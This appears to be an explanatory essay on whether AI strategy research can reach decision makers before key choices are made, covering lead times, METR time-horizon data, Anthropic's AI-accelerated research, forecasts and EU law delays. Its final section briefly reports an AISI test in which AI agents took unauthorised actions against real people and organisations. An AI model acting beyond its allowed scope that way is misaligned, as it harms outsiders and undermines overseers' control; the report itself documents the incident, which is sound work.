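# Whether strategic analysis can arrive in time to influence AI development

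## What the question asks and what would count as being in time

Strategic analysis of artificial intelligence (AI) is research on which decisions about AI matter most, what they would lead to, and what people should do about them. Some of it is ordinary policy research, such as a study of how a licensing law for AI developers might work. Some is more abstract work on how the whole transition to advanced AI could go, which its practitioners often call macrostrategy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term strategic analysis in the last chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, where he recommended it alongside building a capable community that could respond to new information, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 29*. Bostrom considered an important part of this work to be the search for "crucial considerations", ideas that could change a person's views so much that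 an intervention that had looked helpful would now look harmful. Karnofsky writes in *AI Strategy Nearcasting* that people who want to act face the same difficulty, because many steps that would help under one theory of how AI will develop would do damage under another.

The questions can be concrete. 80,000 Hours' *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, an older manual from a careers charity, gives the example of whether we should want AI to be narrowly or widely distributed. *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, a 2017 essay by a project manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, includes the question of whether a country should want a national AI laboratory. *Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay on research priorities, lists the question of which of a society's checks and balances will stop working once AI plays a large enough role in government and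 the economy. Somebody would have to find and repair those before they fail.

80,000 Hours guesses in *Macrostrategy research* that there are only dozens of dedicated researchers on the AI side of macrostrategy. The employers it lists include research groups such as Forethought and the AI Futures Project, several grantmakers, and the "preparedness" teams of some AI companies. It lists no government bodies, although governments have AI safety institutes and the European Union has an AI Office. Policy institutes work closer to officials. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, compare high-level views of how to get through the AI transition without a takeover by misaligned AI, a war over the technology or a seizure of power by a small group. At RAND, an American research institute, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) draw lessons for the U.S. government from six archetypal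 strategies in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*.

The possible users are a much larger group. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists key actors including AI companies and the people inside them, chip suppliers, national governments, standards bodies, international organisations, the public and the press. 80,000 Hours adds grantmakers and nonprofit founders, whose priorities can reach officials indirectly. Which of these could act on a given analysis depends on the date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* sketches a scenario in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027. In that scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds the decisive systems, and no binding international agreement on them exists, so advice to a future treaty body would have no reader.

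### The pessimistic argument

Most worry about deadlines concerns transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to or greater than that of the industrial revolution. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when AI reaches a stated level of capability or effect. Timelines differ by decades. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work as a good example of a long timeline.

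The deadline for analysis depends on the decision window, the period in which a given choice is still open and people can influence it with reasonable effort. Each choice has its own window, which may close well before the technology arrives, for instance when two governments commit themselves to a race, or may stay open for years afterwards. A timeline for the technology therefore does not by itself give a deadline for analysis.

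People fear that an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research, would close many windows for influence at around the same time. *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, explains that AI companies already use their models to debug code, design experiments and fine-tune other models. Better models do more of this work, which yields better models sooner, and progress that people had expected to take years could happen in months. Institutions would then have to absorb far more change in a year than they ever have.

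The pessimistic argument runs as follows.

1. People will make the most important choices about AI within a few years.
2. Useful analysis takes longer than that to produce and to put to use.
3. Nobody will be able to revise those choices later.
4. Neither help from AI nor delay will change this.

Therefore new strategic analysis cannot matter.

Many writers accept that time is short without concluding that strategic analysis is futile. In *Before AGI arrives*, Sucha (2025) puts the critical window at three to five years, from 2025 to 2030, before the potential emergence of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work). He thinks democracies should use those years to establish effective governance. The Centre for Future Generations also treats a narrowing window as a reason to hurry. The pessimistic conclusion depends on the further claim that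 analysis is too slow.

Some evidence supports that claim. The Centre for Future Generations points out that the EU's AI Act took over three years to pass. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reports a complaint by Chris Meserole, the head of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, that an international standard on AI risk management took four to five years to develop. However, these times are for negotiating and drafting rules, most of which happens after somebody has had the idea. They show that this final stage alone can take up a window of a few years when a legislature or a standards committee is using the analysis. A company that changes its own release procedure, or a funder that moves a grant, doesn't have to go through that stage.

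The claim that choices can't be undone is plausible for some choices and weak for others. The 2017 essay observed that it is hard to get a law passed and then soon pass its exact opposite, and that it is much easier to start an arms race than to stop one. Its author concluded that people should hold off on most concrete proposals until the strategic situation was clearer. The author has since marked the essay as no longer endorsed, so it is evidence of how people in the field reasoned in 2017, not of what they recommend now. Budgets, company policies and technical standards do change, and late analysis can still help correct them. *Which questions can't we punt?* lists which early actions will be hard to reverse among the questions to investigate.

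The fourth premise rules out two ways around the argument. One is deferral, which means leaving a question until AI systems or better-informed people can answer it with less effort. The other is slowing AI development so that the windows stay open longer. If either works for an important choice, the argument fails for that choice.

Even if we grant every premise, the conclusion applies only to new analysis and only to the most important choices. Existing research that nobody has yet applied could still matter. The premises also treat the time left as known. Someone who thinks it will *probably* be too short can conclude only that new analysis will probably come too late, not that it "cannot matter".

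Another argument leads to similar advice but doesn't depend on how much time is left. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of a think tank that does advocacy, argues that the field already knows enough to act. It contends that companies and governments leave known good practices unused because hardly anyone in power believes the danger is real, so an extra hour does more good spent meeting an official than doing research. The author declares the conflict of interest and asks readers to discount the argument accordingly. The 2017 diagnosis from Oxford was the opposite, that unanswered strategic questions were holding up everything else. The two could both be right, either because the bottleneck changed between 2017 and 2026 or because different questions had different bottlenecks in the same year. The 2026 essay does allow that open questions,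 such as the moral status of digital minds, still need research.

### Lead time against time left

Lead time is the time from starting work on a question to the moment its answer can change a decision. It has three parts. Research time runs until there is an answer somebody could act on. Uptake is the set of steps by which finished analysis reaches decision makers and is used by them: the briefing, the second briefing, the adviser who repeats the point to a minister. Implementation time is what the decision maker then needs to turn a conclusion into a law, a budget line or an instruction to staff. Analysis is in time if

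research time + uptake time + implementation time < time left in the decision window.

Nobody knows the right-hand side, and the left-hand side is a guess as well, so in practice the condition yields a probability. That probability is the first factor in the expected value of a piece of work:

expected value = chance of being in time × chance of being used, if in time × value of the better decision.

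The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a government is considering whether to license very large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. A thorough study would take nine months of research, four months to reach the right officials and five months for them to act on it, a lead time of 18 months. A short memo on one part of the question would take two months for each stage, or six in all. Suppose also that the time left before the window closes follows an exponential distribution, so a window that is still open has the same chance of closing each month. The chance that the window stays open longer than a lead time *L* is then e^(−*L*/*m*), where *m* is the average time left.

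| Lead time | Average time left: 36 months | Average time left: 12 months | Even odds between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 85% | 61% | 73% |
| 18 months | 61% | 22% | 41% |

The chance of arriving in time depends here only on the ratio of lead time to average time left, so 61% appears twice, once for six months against twelve and once for eighteen against thirty-six. The last column is for someone who gives each of the two averages a probability of one half. In the 22% cell, the study takes 1.5 times the average time left, but it can still arrive in time because some windows stay open much longer than the average.

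This depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. If everyone knew that the window would close in exactly 36 months, both the study and the memo would be certain to arrive in time. If everyone knew it would close in exactly 12, the pessimist would be right that the study "cannot" arrive in time. A vote with a fixed date comes close to that kind of certainty, but the date at which AI companies automate their own research is far less certain.

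Uncertainty about the lead time helps a little. Suppose the thorough study is equally likely to need 6 months or 30, for the same average of 18. Its chance of being in time rises from 61% to 64% when the average time left is 36 months, and from 22% to 34% when the average is 12. The chance rises because finishing 12 months early adds more to it than finishing 12 months late takes away. A project can get some of the same benefit by producing a partial answer early.

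### In time, and then used

A study can arrive years early and still change nothing. The clearest example in the 2026 essay on political will is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, a check meant to stop people from buying the ingredients of a dangerous pathogen. Experts have long advocated it and the American government's AI Action Plan mentions it, yet the author notes that it is still not mandatory. The time for research on screening is long past, but uptake and implementation are still missing.

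The essay describes uptake as a ladder. A policymaker first learns that serious people see a big problem, then becomes convinced of it, then pushes for action, and at the top keeps pushing even when doing so requires sacrifice or they have few allies. By the author's count, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control over AI, and roughly three had reached the top rung. These are one advocate's tallies, and public remarks are an imperfect guide to what legislators believe. Still, anyone whose report needs a champion in Congress has very few members to approach.

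Arriving during a policy window does not guarantee influence either. A policy window is a short period, often after a striking event, when officials will consider proposals they ignored before. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 opened one, and policy organisations worried about advanced AI put a great deal of work into using it. Two years later, Leicht (2024) judged in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the window had been too small for their ambitions. Macrostrategy has a further handicap because, as 80,000 Hours concedes, its topics are often abstract and do not always suggest an immediate policy.

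The last factor, the value of the better decision, is the hardest to put a number on. It has to be measured against what would have happened otherwise. *Framing AI strategy*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, judges a plan this way, by how much trying to carry it out improves important decisions. If the minister would have made the same choice anyway, the value is zero, however good the study. Bostrom, in the reading-group summary, describes a discovery as making information available earlier. That is worth little for many questions in mathematics or philosophy, but it may be worth a great deal when the question is about the safety of a system that a company is about to build. The value can also be negative. If Karnofsky is right that the same action helps under one theory and harms under another, confident analysis built on the wrong theory is worse than no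 analysis.

In the illustration, if the thorough study has a one-in-ten chance of being used once it arrives, its expected value is about 6% of the value of the better decision when the average time left is 36 months, and about 2% when it is 12 months. Whether 2% justifies a year and a half of somebody's work depends on how much is at stake, and for choices about transformative AI the stakes could be large enough. But multiplying a small chance by an enormous guessed value can justify almost anything, so it is more useful to compare two things the same researcher might do. If the memo and the study are equally likely to be used once they arrive, the study has to improve the decision about 1.4 times as much as the memo to be the better choice when the average time left is 36 months, and 2.7 times as much when it is 12 months.

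## Which decisions are at stake and how soon they may be made

The pessimistic argument assumes that people will make the most important choices about AI together, soon and permanently. Strategic analysts mostly study six kinds of choice, which differ in who makes them and how easily they can be undone.

| Decision | Who decides | What closes the window | How reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to automate AI research, and on what conditions | Company leaders and research teams; governments can set conditions | Staff come to depend on work they can no longer check, or rivals would overtake a company that stopped | Easy at first, harder with each model that helps build the next |
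| Releasing model weights | The developer | Publication | Irreversible for that model |
| Safety rules inside laboratories | Executives and boards | The next training run or launch under those rules | The rules are easy to change; the results of a lapse may not be |
| National law | Legislatures, agencies and courts | A majority dissolves, or one law bars others | Slow, but common |
| Agreements between states | Governments, above all those of the US and China | One side won't give up its lead, or neither can check on the other | States can withdraw; lost trust is slow to return |
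| Who controls the most capable systems | Founders, boards, shareholders and governments | One group gets so far ahead that nobody can overrule it | Open to amendment until then, perhaps never afterwards |

Companies automate their research in small steps. A team lets a model write code, then lets it run experiments, and nobody has to decide to automate the whole laboratory. Setting the safety conditions for that automation is closer to a single decision. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has set itself a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its AI development. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Anyone who wants stricter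 conditions has to make the case before the company's staff come to rely on the systems concerned.

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Once a developer posts the weights for download, it can't recall the copies on other people's machines, even if the model is later found to be dangerous. A developer that withholds the weights can still publish them later. This favours waiting while the analysis is unfinished, although waiting keeps the option open only until a competitor publishes an equally capable model. Developers face the same decision with each new model, so a study finished too late for one release may still inform the next.

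Laboratories often rewrite their own rules. Anthropic has several times revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules that tie its safeguards to what its models can do. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised in November 2026 that the company would announce new safety and security steps within weeks. An outsider with a good proposal ready had a chance to influence those steps.

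People in the middle of a legislative fight can't easily tell how much time they have left to influence it. In 2025 American safety advocates argued over preemption, a federal law that would override the states' own AI laws. Anton Leicht and Dean Ball urged them to accept it at once in exchange for federal rules on the most advanced systems. Leicht and Ball expected child safety and jobs to crowd out the subject, and industry money to weaken the advocates further. Shakeel Hashim replied in Transformer's *A deal not worth making* that voters were worried about AI and that supporters of preemption had failed to find even 50 votes in the Senate, so there was no need to concede much. In 2026 people still disagreed about what a federal law should contain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote an essay proposing five elements as a minimum and opposing broad preemption, which the blogger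 Zvi Mowshowitz critiques in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Legislators can amend a statute after it passes, as they have with the EU's AI Act, but those who want the change need enough votes at that point.

Agreements between states depend mainly on the United States and China. A government that thinks it is about to win the AI race has little reason to sign one. Governments also have little reason to trust each other to comply if they can't inspect each other's data centres. The chance of an agreement could also grow with time, because leaders who dismiss the danger as speculation may take it seriously once they have seen what later systems do.

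Company law partly determines who controls AI, and the dates of some of these decisions are public. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public in November 2026. Founders can set voting rights far more easily before outside shareholders buy in. In the extreme case, a company or government would have AI systems that left courts, voters and rivals unable to constrain it.

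The third premise, that nobody will be able to revise the choices, is therefore true of published weights and of a lead that nobody can challenge, but not of most company rules and statutes. Even a rule that can be revised can do permanent damage while it is in force. For example, if somebody steals a model because a laboratory's security rules are too weak, the thief keeps the model even if the laboratory tightens the rules the next day.

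### METR's time horizons

How soon the windows close depends partly on how fast AI is improving. The best-known measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a human expert needs, the curve has the form

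chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The system succeeds half the time when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. If *β* were 1, a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours. The horizon measures how hard a task the system can manage, and a system may finish a "12-hour" task in much less than 12 hours.

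Time horizons have grown very quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The 2025 paper put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, calculates from METR's January 2026 update that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post attributes some of that growth to a one-off increase in the share of computing power that companies devote to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share is large.

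METR then ran short of hard enough tasks. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes a METR researcher calling the measurement "extremely noisy". METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its suite had relatively few tasks left that the newest models could not do, and said it was working to raise the ceiling. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on 8 May, it warned there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Since then the chart has been a poor guide to the strongest systems. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, points out that plenty of headroom remains at a success threshold of 80% or 95%. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* also objects that a 50% threshold shows nothing about reliability and that software tasks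 are not general intelligence. METR largely agrees about the tasks. It warns on its time-horizons page that real work is messier, that agents do worse on messy tasks, and that its human timings reflect a new hire rather than somebody who knows the project.

To date a decision from a time horizon, one also has to specify what length of task matters. A working month is about 160 hours, ten times the 16-hour ceiling. If the true horizon was 16 hours in May 2026, it would reach a month by May 2027 if it grew tenfold a year, or by about April 2028 at the older rate of doubling every seven months. Either date falls within the few years that the pessimist has in mind. But nobody knows whether being able to complete month-long software tasks at 50% reliability is enough to run a research programme.

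### How much AI speeds up AI research

The laboratories have more direct evidence, but it varies widely depending on what they count. Anthropic's developers produced about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents existed. The Decoder reports that Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the true gain. In a survey of 130 employees in March 2026, the median respondent thought that Mythos Preview had multiplied their output by four, and the company suspected that the real figure was lower. By October, staff who used the best internal model claimed on average to be about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Respondents to a wider survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any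 group, probably because they remembered earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

An eightfold increase in code can mean a much smaller increase in research output. A reader of a post by the METR researcher Kwa shows this with a simple case. Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding and half on everything else, and each result needs both in fixed proportion. If coding becomes instantaneous, the researcher can spend the whole day on everything else, but output and the amount of *useful* code at most double. An eightfold rise in code would mean that the other work has become faster too, or that people write more code for each result now that coding takes less effort.

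The most thorough outside check appeared on 5 November 2026, after METR's staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, drawing on internal data and about fifteen interviews. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other choices of method give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models.

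Most of the remaining evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's public figure was higher than an earlier estimate of 1.7, from Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, because it included newer, unreleased models. Analysts who can study only released models will tend to notice an acceleration late.

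METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If Anthropic's pace is 2.0 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI contributes 0.8, and the pace without it would be 1.2 times the old one. AI alone would then have not quite doubled the pace. Whether the company has reached its own threshold therefore depends on a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

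Anthropic's judgement on this changed within three months. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of July had plausibly crossed the threshold already, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, and that a day earlier it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet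 the threshold. A researcher who began a year-long study in August on the right conditions for automated AI research would have been three months into it when Anthropic said the threshold had been met.

That still leaves open whether the feedback loops can sustain themselves. Suppose one improvement in AI takes a year and makes research 30% faster. If the next improvement is equally hard, it takes about nine months, the one after that takes less, and progress accelerates. If it is 50% harder, it takes almost fourteen months despite the faster research, and progress slows unless the company adds people or chips. A loop is self-sustaining only if research speed increases by more than difficulty does. Cunningham and colleagues found in September 2026 that the loops were not yet self-sustaining.

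METR's later report doesn't contradict them. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could happen soon. METR also saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data for the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

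Agents working alone have done much worse than agents working with researchers. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to work on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. Human volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while humans spend roughly $2,500 for each 1%. Newer models have since replaced both. OpenAI's more recent figures, from September 2026, also suggest that agents still need human help. It announced an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks of a few days, but people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that were four to eight hours long.

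### What the forecasts date

Published forecasts of advanced AI range from 2027 to 2050, but they refer to different events, so two people whose dates are twenty years apart may expect much the same progress by 2028. The AI Futures Project forecasts an automated coder, a system that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. *AI 2027*, the scenario its leaders published in 2025, dated a roughly similar system to March 2027. OpenAI has a target for an automated AI researcher, which is a harder job than coding. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours extended Anthropic's ratings of how much of its research Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

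Other forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which forecasters define in incompatible ways. The forecasting site Metaculus has one question about "weakly general" AI, a single system that passes a short list of tests, and another about a general system that must also be able to assemble a complicated model car. The Forecasting Research Institute polls experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction. To count as AGI in its survey, AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

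| Event | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Coding at a leading AI company automated | *AI 2027* scenario, 2025 | March 2027 |
| Anthropic's research close to fully automated | Todd's extrapolation, 2026 | End of 2027 |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI's target | March 2028 |
| "Weakly general" AI | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 |
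| AGI in the panel's sense, if it comes before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | 2047 (superforecasters), 2050 (experts) |

These dates also differ in kind. A scenario describes one way events might go, a company's target is partly an ambition, and an extrapolation assumes that the trend continues. Only the Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute dates summarise what a group of people believe, and the Institute's dates leave out the possibility that AGI does not arrive this century.

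Forecasts mostly moved earlier during 2026, at least among people who follow the laboratories closely. Mowshowitz writes that METR's November report led many to shorten their timelines, and that the well-known forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. OpenAI kept its target of March 2028, which The Indian Express was still reporting in November. The Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute figures are from the summer, so they can't reflect METR's findings.

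There is also evidence for later dates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would imply. Mowshowitz, looking at Anthropic, puts events several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. Both can be right, because Naam measures reliability on messy work at OpenAI and Mowshowitz measures the pace of improvement on tidy tasks at Anthropic. What happens inside the companies matters more for the decision to automate research than benchmark scores do, so data like Naam's is the better guide where it exists. He concedes that Anthropic has not released comparably detailed data.

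### Several windows and no common deadline

The first premise is that people will make the most important choices within a few years. This is close to certain for the conditions on automated research, because companies are settling them now, and plausible for control over the strongest systems. For national law and agreements between states, it depends on forecasts that nobody can yet verify. Each future model will also require a new decision about its weights. No single deadline applies to all these choices, even if progress is very fast.

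"The deadline" for these decisions could mean when the first of the six windows closes or when the last does, and the two can be years apart. In a hypothetical case where each window has an average of 36 months left and the same chance of closing every month, independently of the others, the first closes after 6 months on average and the last after 88.

If there may also be an intelligence explosion that would close every remaining window at once, and it too is 36 months away on average, the first window closes after about 5 months and the last after about 31. The possible explosion removes most of the time before the last window closes but hardly any of the time before the first one does. Someone who becomes convinced that an explosion is likely should therefore plan for much less time to work on the choices that would otherwise have stayed open longest, perhaps a treaty. They have little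 reason to change a study that has to be ready for the next model release.

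## How long analysis takes to reach a decision maker

In documented cases, analysis of AI has taken from about a week to more than seven years to produce and put to use. The pessimistic argument's second premise, that useful analysis takes too long, therefore can't be true of analysis in general. The time depends on the question and, even more, on what the reader has to do before acting on the answer.

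Most studies of the lag between research and its use come from medicine, where people often cite a figure of 17 years. Morris, Wooding and Grant reviewed 23 of these studies in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (2011) and found that few were comparable, because they measured the lag between different points. Measurements of the lag for AI analysis have the same problem. They could start when somebody first raises a question or when a researcher gets a grant to study it, and end at publication or on the day a law takes effect. Looking at the stages separately is more informative.

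### Choosing the question

Research can't begin until somebody has a question that research can answer. Carrick Flynn, who wrote the 2017 Oxford essay on careers in AI policy, thought that finding such questions held up everything else. His examples included whether one leading AI power would be safer than several, how to calm an arms race, and how openly researchers should publish. The answers depend on each other. For example, the danger of open publication may depend on whether anyone is racing, and open publication also affects how close the race is. Flynn called the work of separating such questions disentanglement research. EA Forum's *Disentanglement research* repeats his definition, which places this work in fields whose core concepts and methods are still under-defined.

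He expected progress to come in a fixed order. First, a few unusual thinkers would break the tangled problem into narrower questions that ordinary specialists in law, economics or Chinese politics could study. Once their answers showed which policies to pursue, large numbers of lobbyists, officials and managers could get to work. Most concrete policy work would have to wait until then, apart from a few recommendations that looked good on almost any assumption. Hiring would not speed up the first step much, because few people were good at it and the only reliable sign of talent was having done it before.

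If Flynn was right, the lead time of a concrete proposal includes years of earlier thinking that don't appear in any project plan. That is plausible for a broad question, such as whether a country should want a national AI laboratory, but much less plausible for narrow ones. Researchers can test whether a chatbot helps a beginner in a biology laboratory without a theory of arms races. Governments have also acted before the earlier thinking was finished. The European Commission proposed its AI Act less than four years after the essay, when most of Flynn's questions were still open.

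### Research, review and publication

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week randomised trial of whether chatbots help novices with laboratory work. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the first group and five in the second completed the three core tasks, so the models made no detectable difference to the main result.

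The researchers published on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. Analysis and writing took about three times as long as the experiment. Before the experiment, they also had to recruit participants, satisfy an ethics board and register their plans. Participants could use OpenAI's GPT-5 only from 7 August, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only from 18 August, four days before the trial ended. In the month of publication, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had four times GPT-5's time horizon on METR's measure. The researchers warn against using their results to estimate the worst the newest systems could do.

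Even so, the study was too small. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may need larger pilot studies or more weeks in the laboratory. Either change would make the results more reliable, but they would arrive later and describe older models.

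Academic journals can add a year to this. Björk and Solomon (2013), in *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals*, found that papers took an average of 9 months to go from submission to publication in chemistry and 18 in business and economics. AI researchers mostly avoid the wait by posting their papers online first, as Hong and colleagues did, so people read them before journal reviewers have checked them. Hong and colleagues partly made up for the lack of review by registering their main measure in advance and keeping the assessors from knowing who had used an LLM.

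Large reviews of the evidence are slow for a different reason, the number of people involved. National leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI, according to the foreword of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The first full report came out in January 2025, about fourteen months after the summit. The second came out on 3 February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). More than 100 experts worked on it, and an advisory panel from some 30 countries gave technical feedback.

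By then the team had stopped relying on one report a year because the field was moving too quickly, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the first of two interim "Key Updates". *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) lists what changed between January and October 2025. In January, reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were a recent development with uncertain implications. By October, millions of people used them every day. Over the same period, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%.

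The second update, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November. Each update kept the expert input and international backing of the full report but covered only a few topics, so the team saved time mainly by narrowing the question. Australia's Department of Industry notes in *Second key update* (2025) that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. An official choosing between two bills therefore still needs someone to work out what the evidence in the updates or full reports implies for each, which takes more time.

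### Briefing, law and the pacing problem

There is little data on how long briefings take. Authors can shorten this stage by writing for a known event. The second International AI Safety Report, for example, came out shortly before a summit in India. Authors without such an event must find an official with a reason to read their work, and may have to start again if that official changes jobs.

The formal stages are slower and better documented. An American agency that wants a new regulation usually drafts it, gives the public 30 to 60 days to comment, answers the comments and then allows companies time to comply. Legislation usually takes longer. Legal scholars call the tendency of law to fall behind technology the pacing problem. In *Harnessing AI for Global Good*, Wheeler (2025), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, contrasts companies that move fast, and shift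 costs onto others before anyone notices, with democracies that have to build consensus slowly. His one modern exception is nuclear technology, where government policy came before business applications. That precedent is a weak guide to AI, because governments built the first reactors themselves, while companies are building AI. In July 2026 a United Nations panel also found that policymakers were struggling to keep up with AI (Moon, 2026, *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*).

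The EU's AI Act is the best-known example of a slow process. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into products already covered by other EU safety laws. An amending law has since moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The last of these duties will therefore start more than seven years after the proposal. The dates were moved partly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

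The technology changed a great deal in the meantime. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by intended use, but ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had no single purpose. Negotiators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models.

When the final stages take this long, faster research makes little difference. If a year of research had preceded the AI Act's proposal, the lead time to December 2027 would be 91 months, and halving the research time would cut it to 85, a reduction of 7%. For a company that can change its release procedure a month after reading a study, the same six months would cut the lead time from 13 months to 7. Researchers who want to shorten the lead time should therefore look for readers who can act quickly before trying to speed up their own work.

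A slow process also contains more than one decision. During the seven years from the Act's proposal to its enforcement, officials made dozens of smaller choices that analysis could have improved. A study published in 2024, too late for the text of the Act, could still have influenced the technical standards or the 2026 amendment.

### Reports that took days or weeks

Some analysis is very fast. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran cybersecurity tests from 25 to 28 July 2026 in which AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff then reviewed all 122 test runs, using automated scans of the transcripts and expert reading. AISI published the report on 4 August, a week after the discovery, according to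 Stratfor's *Cyber* (2026).

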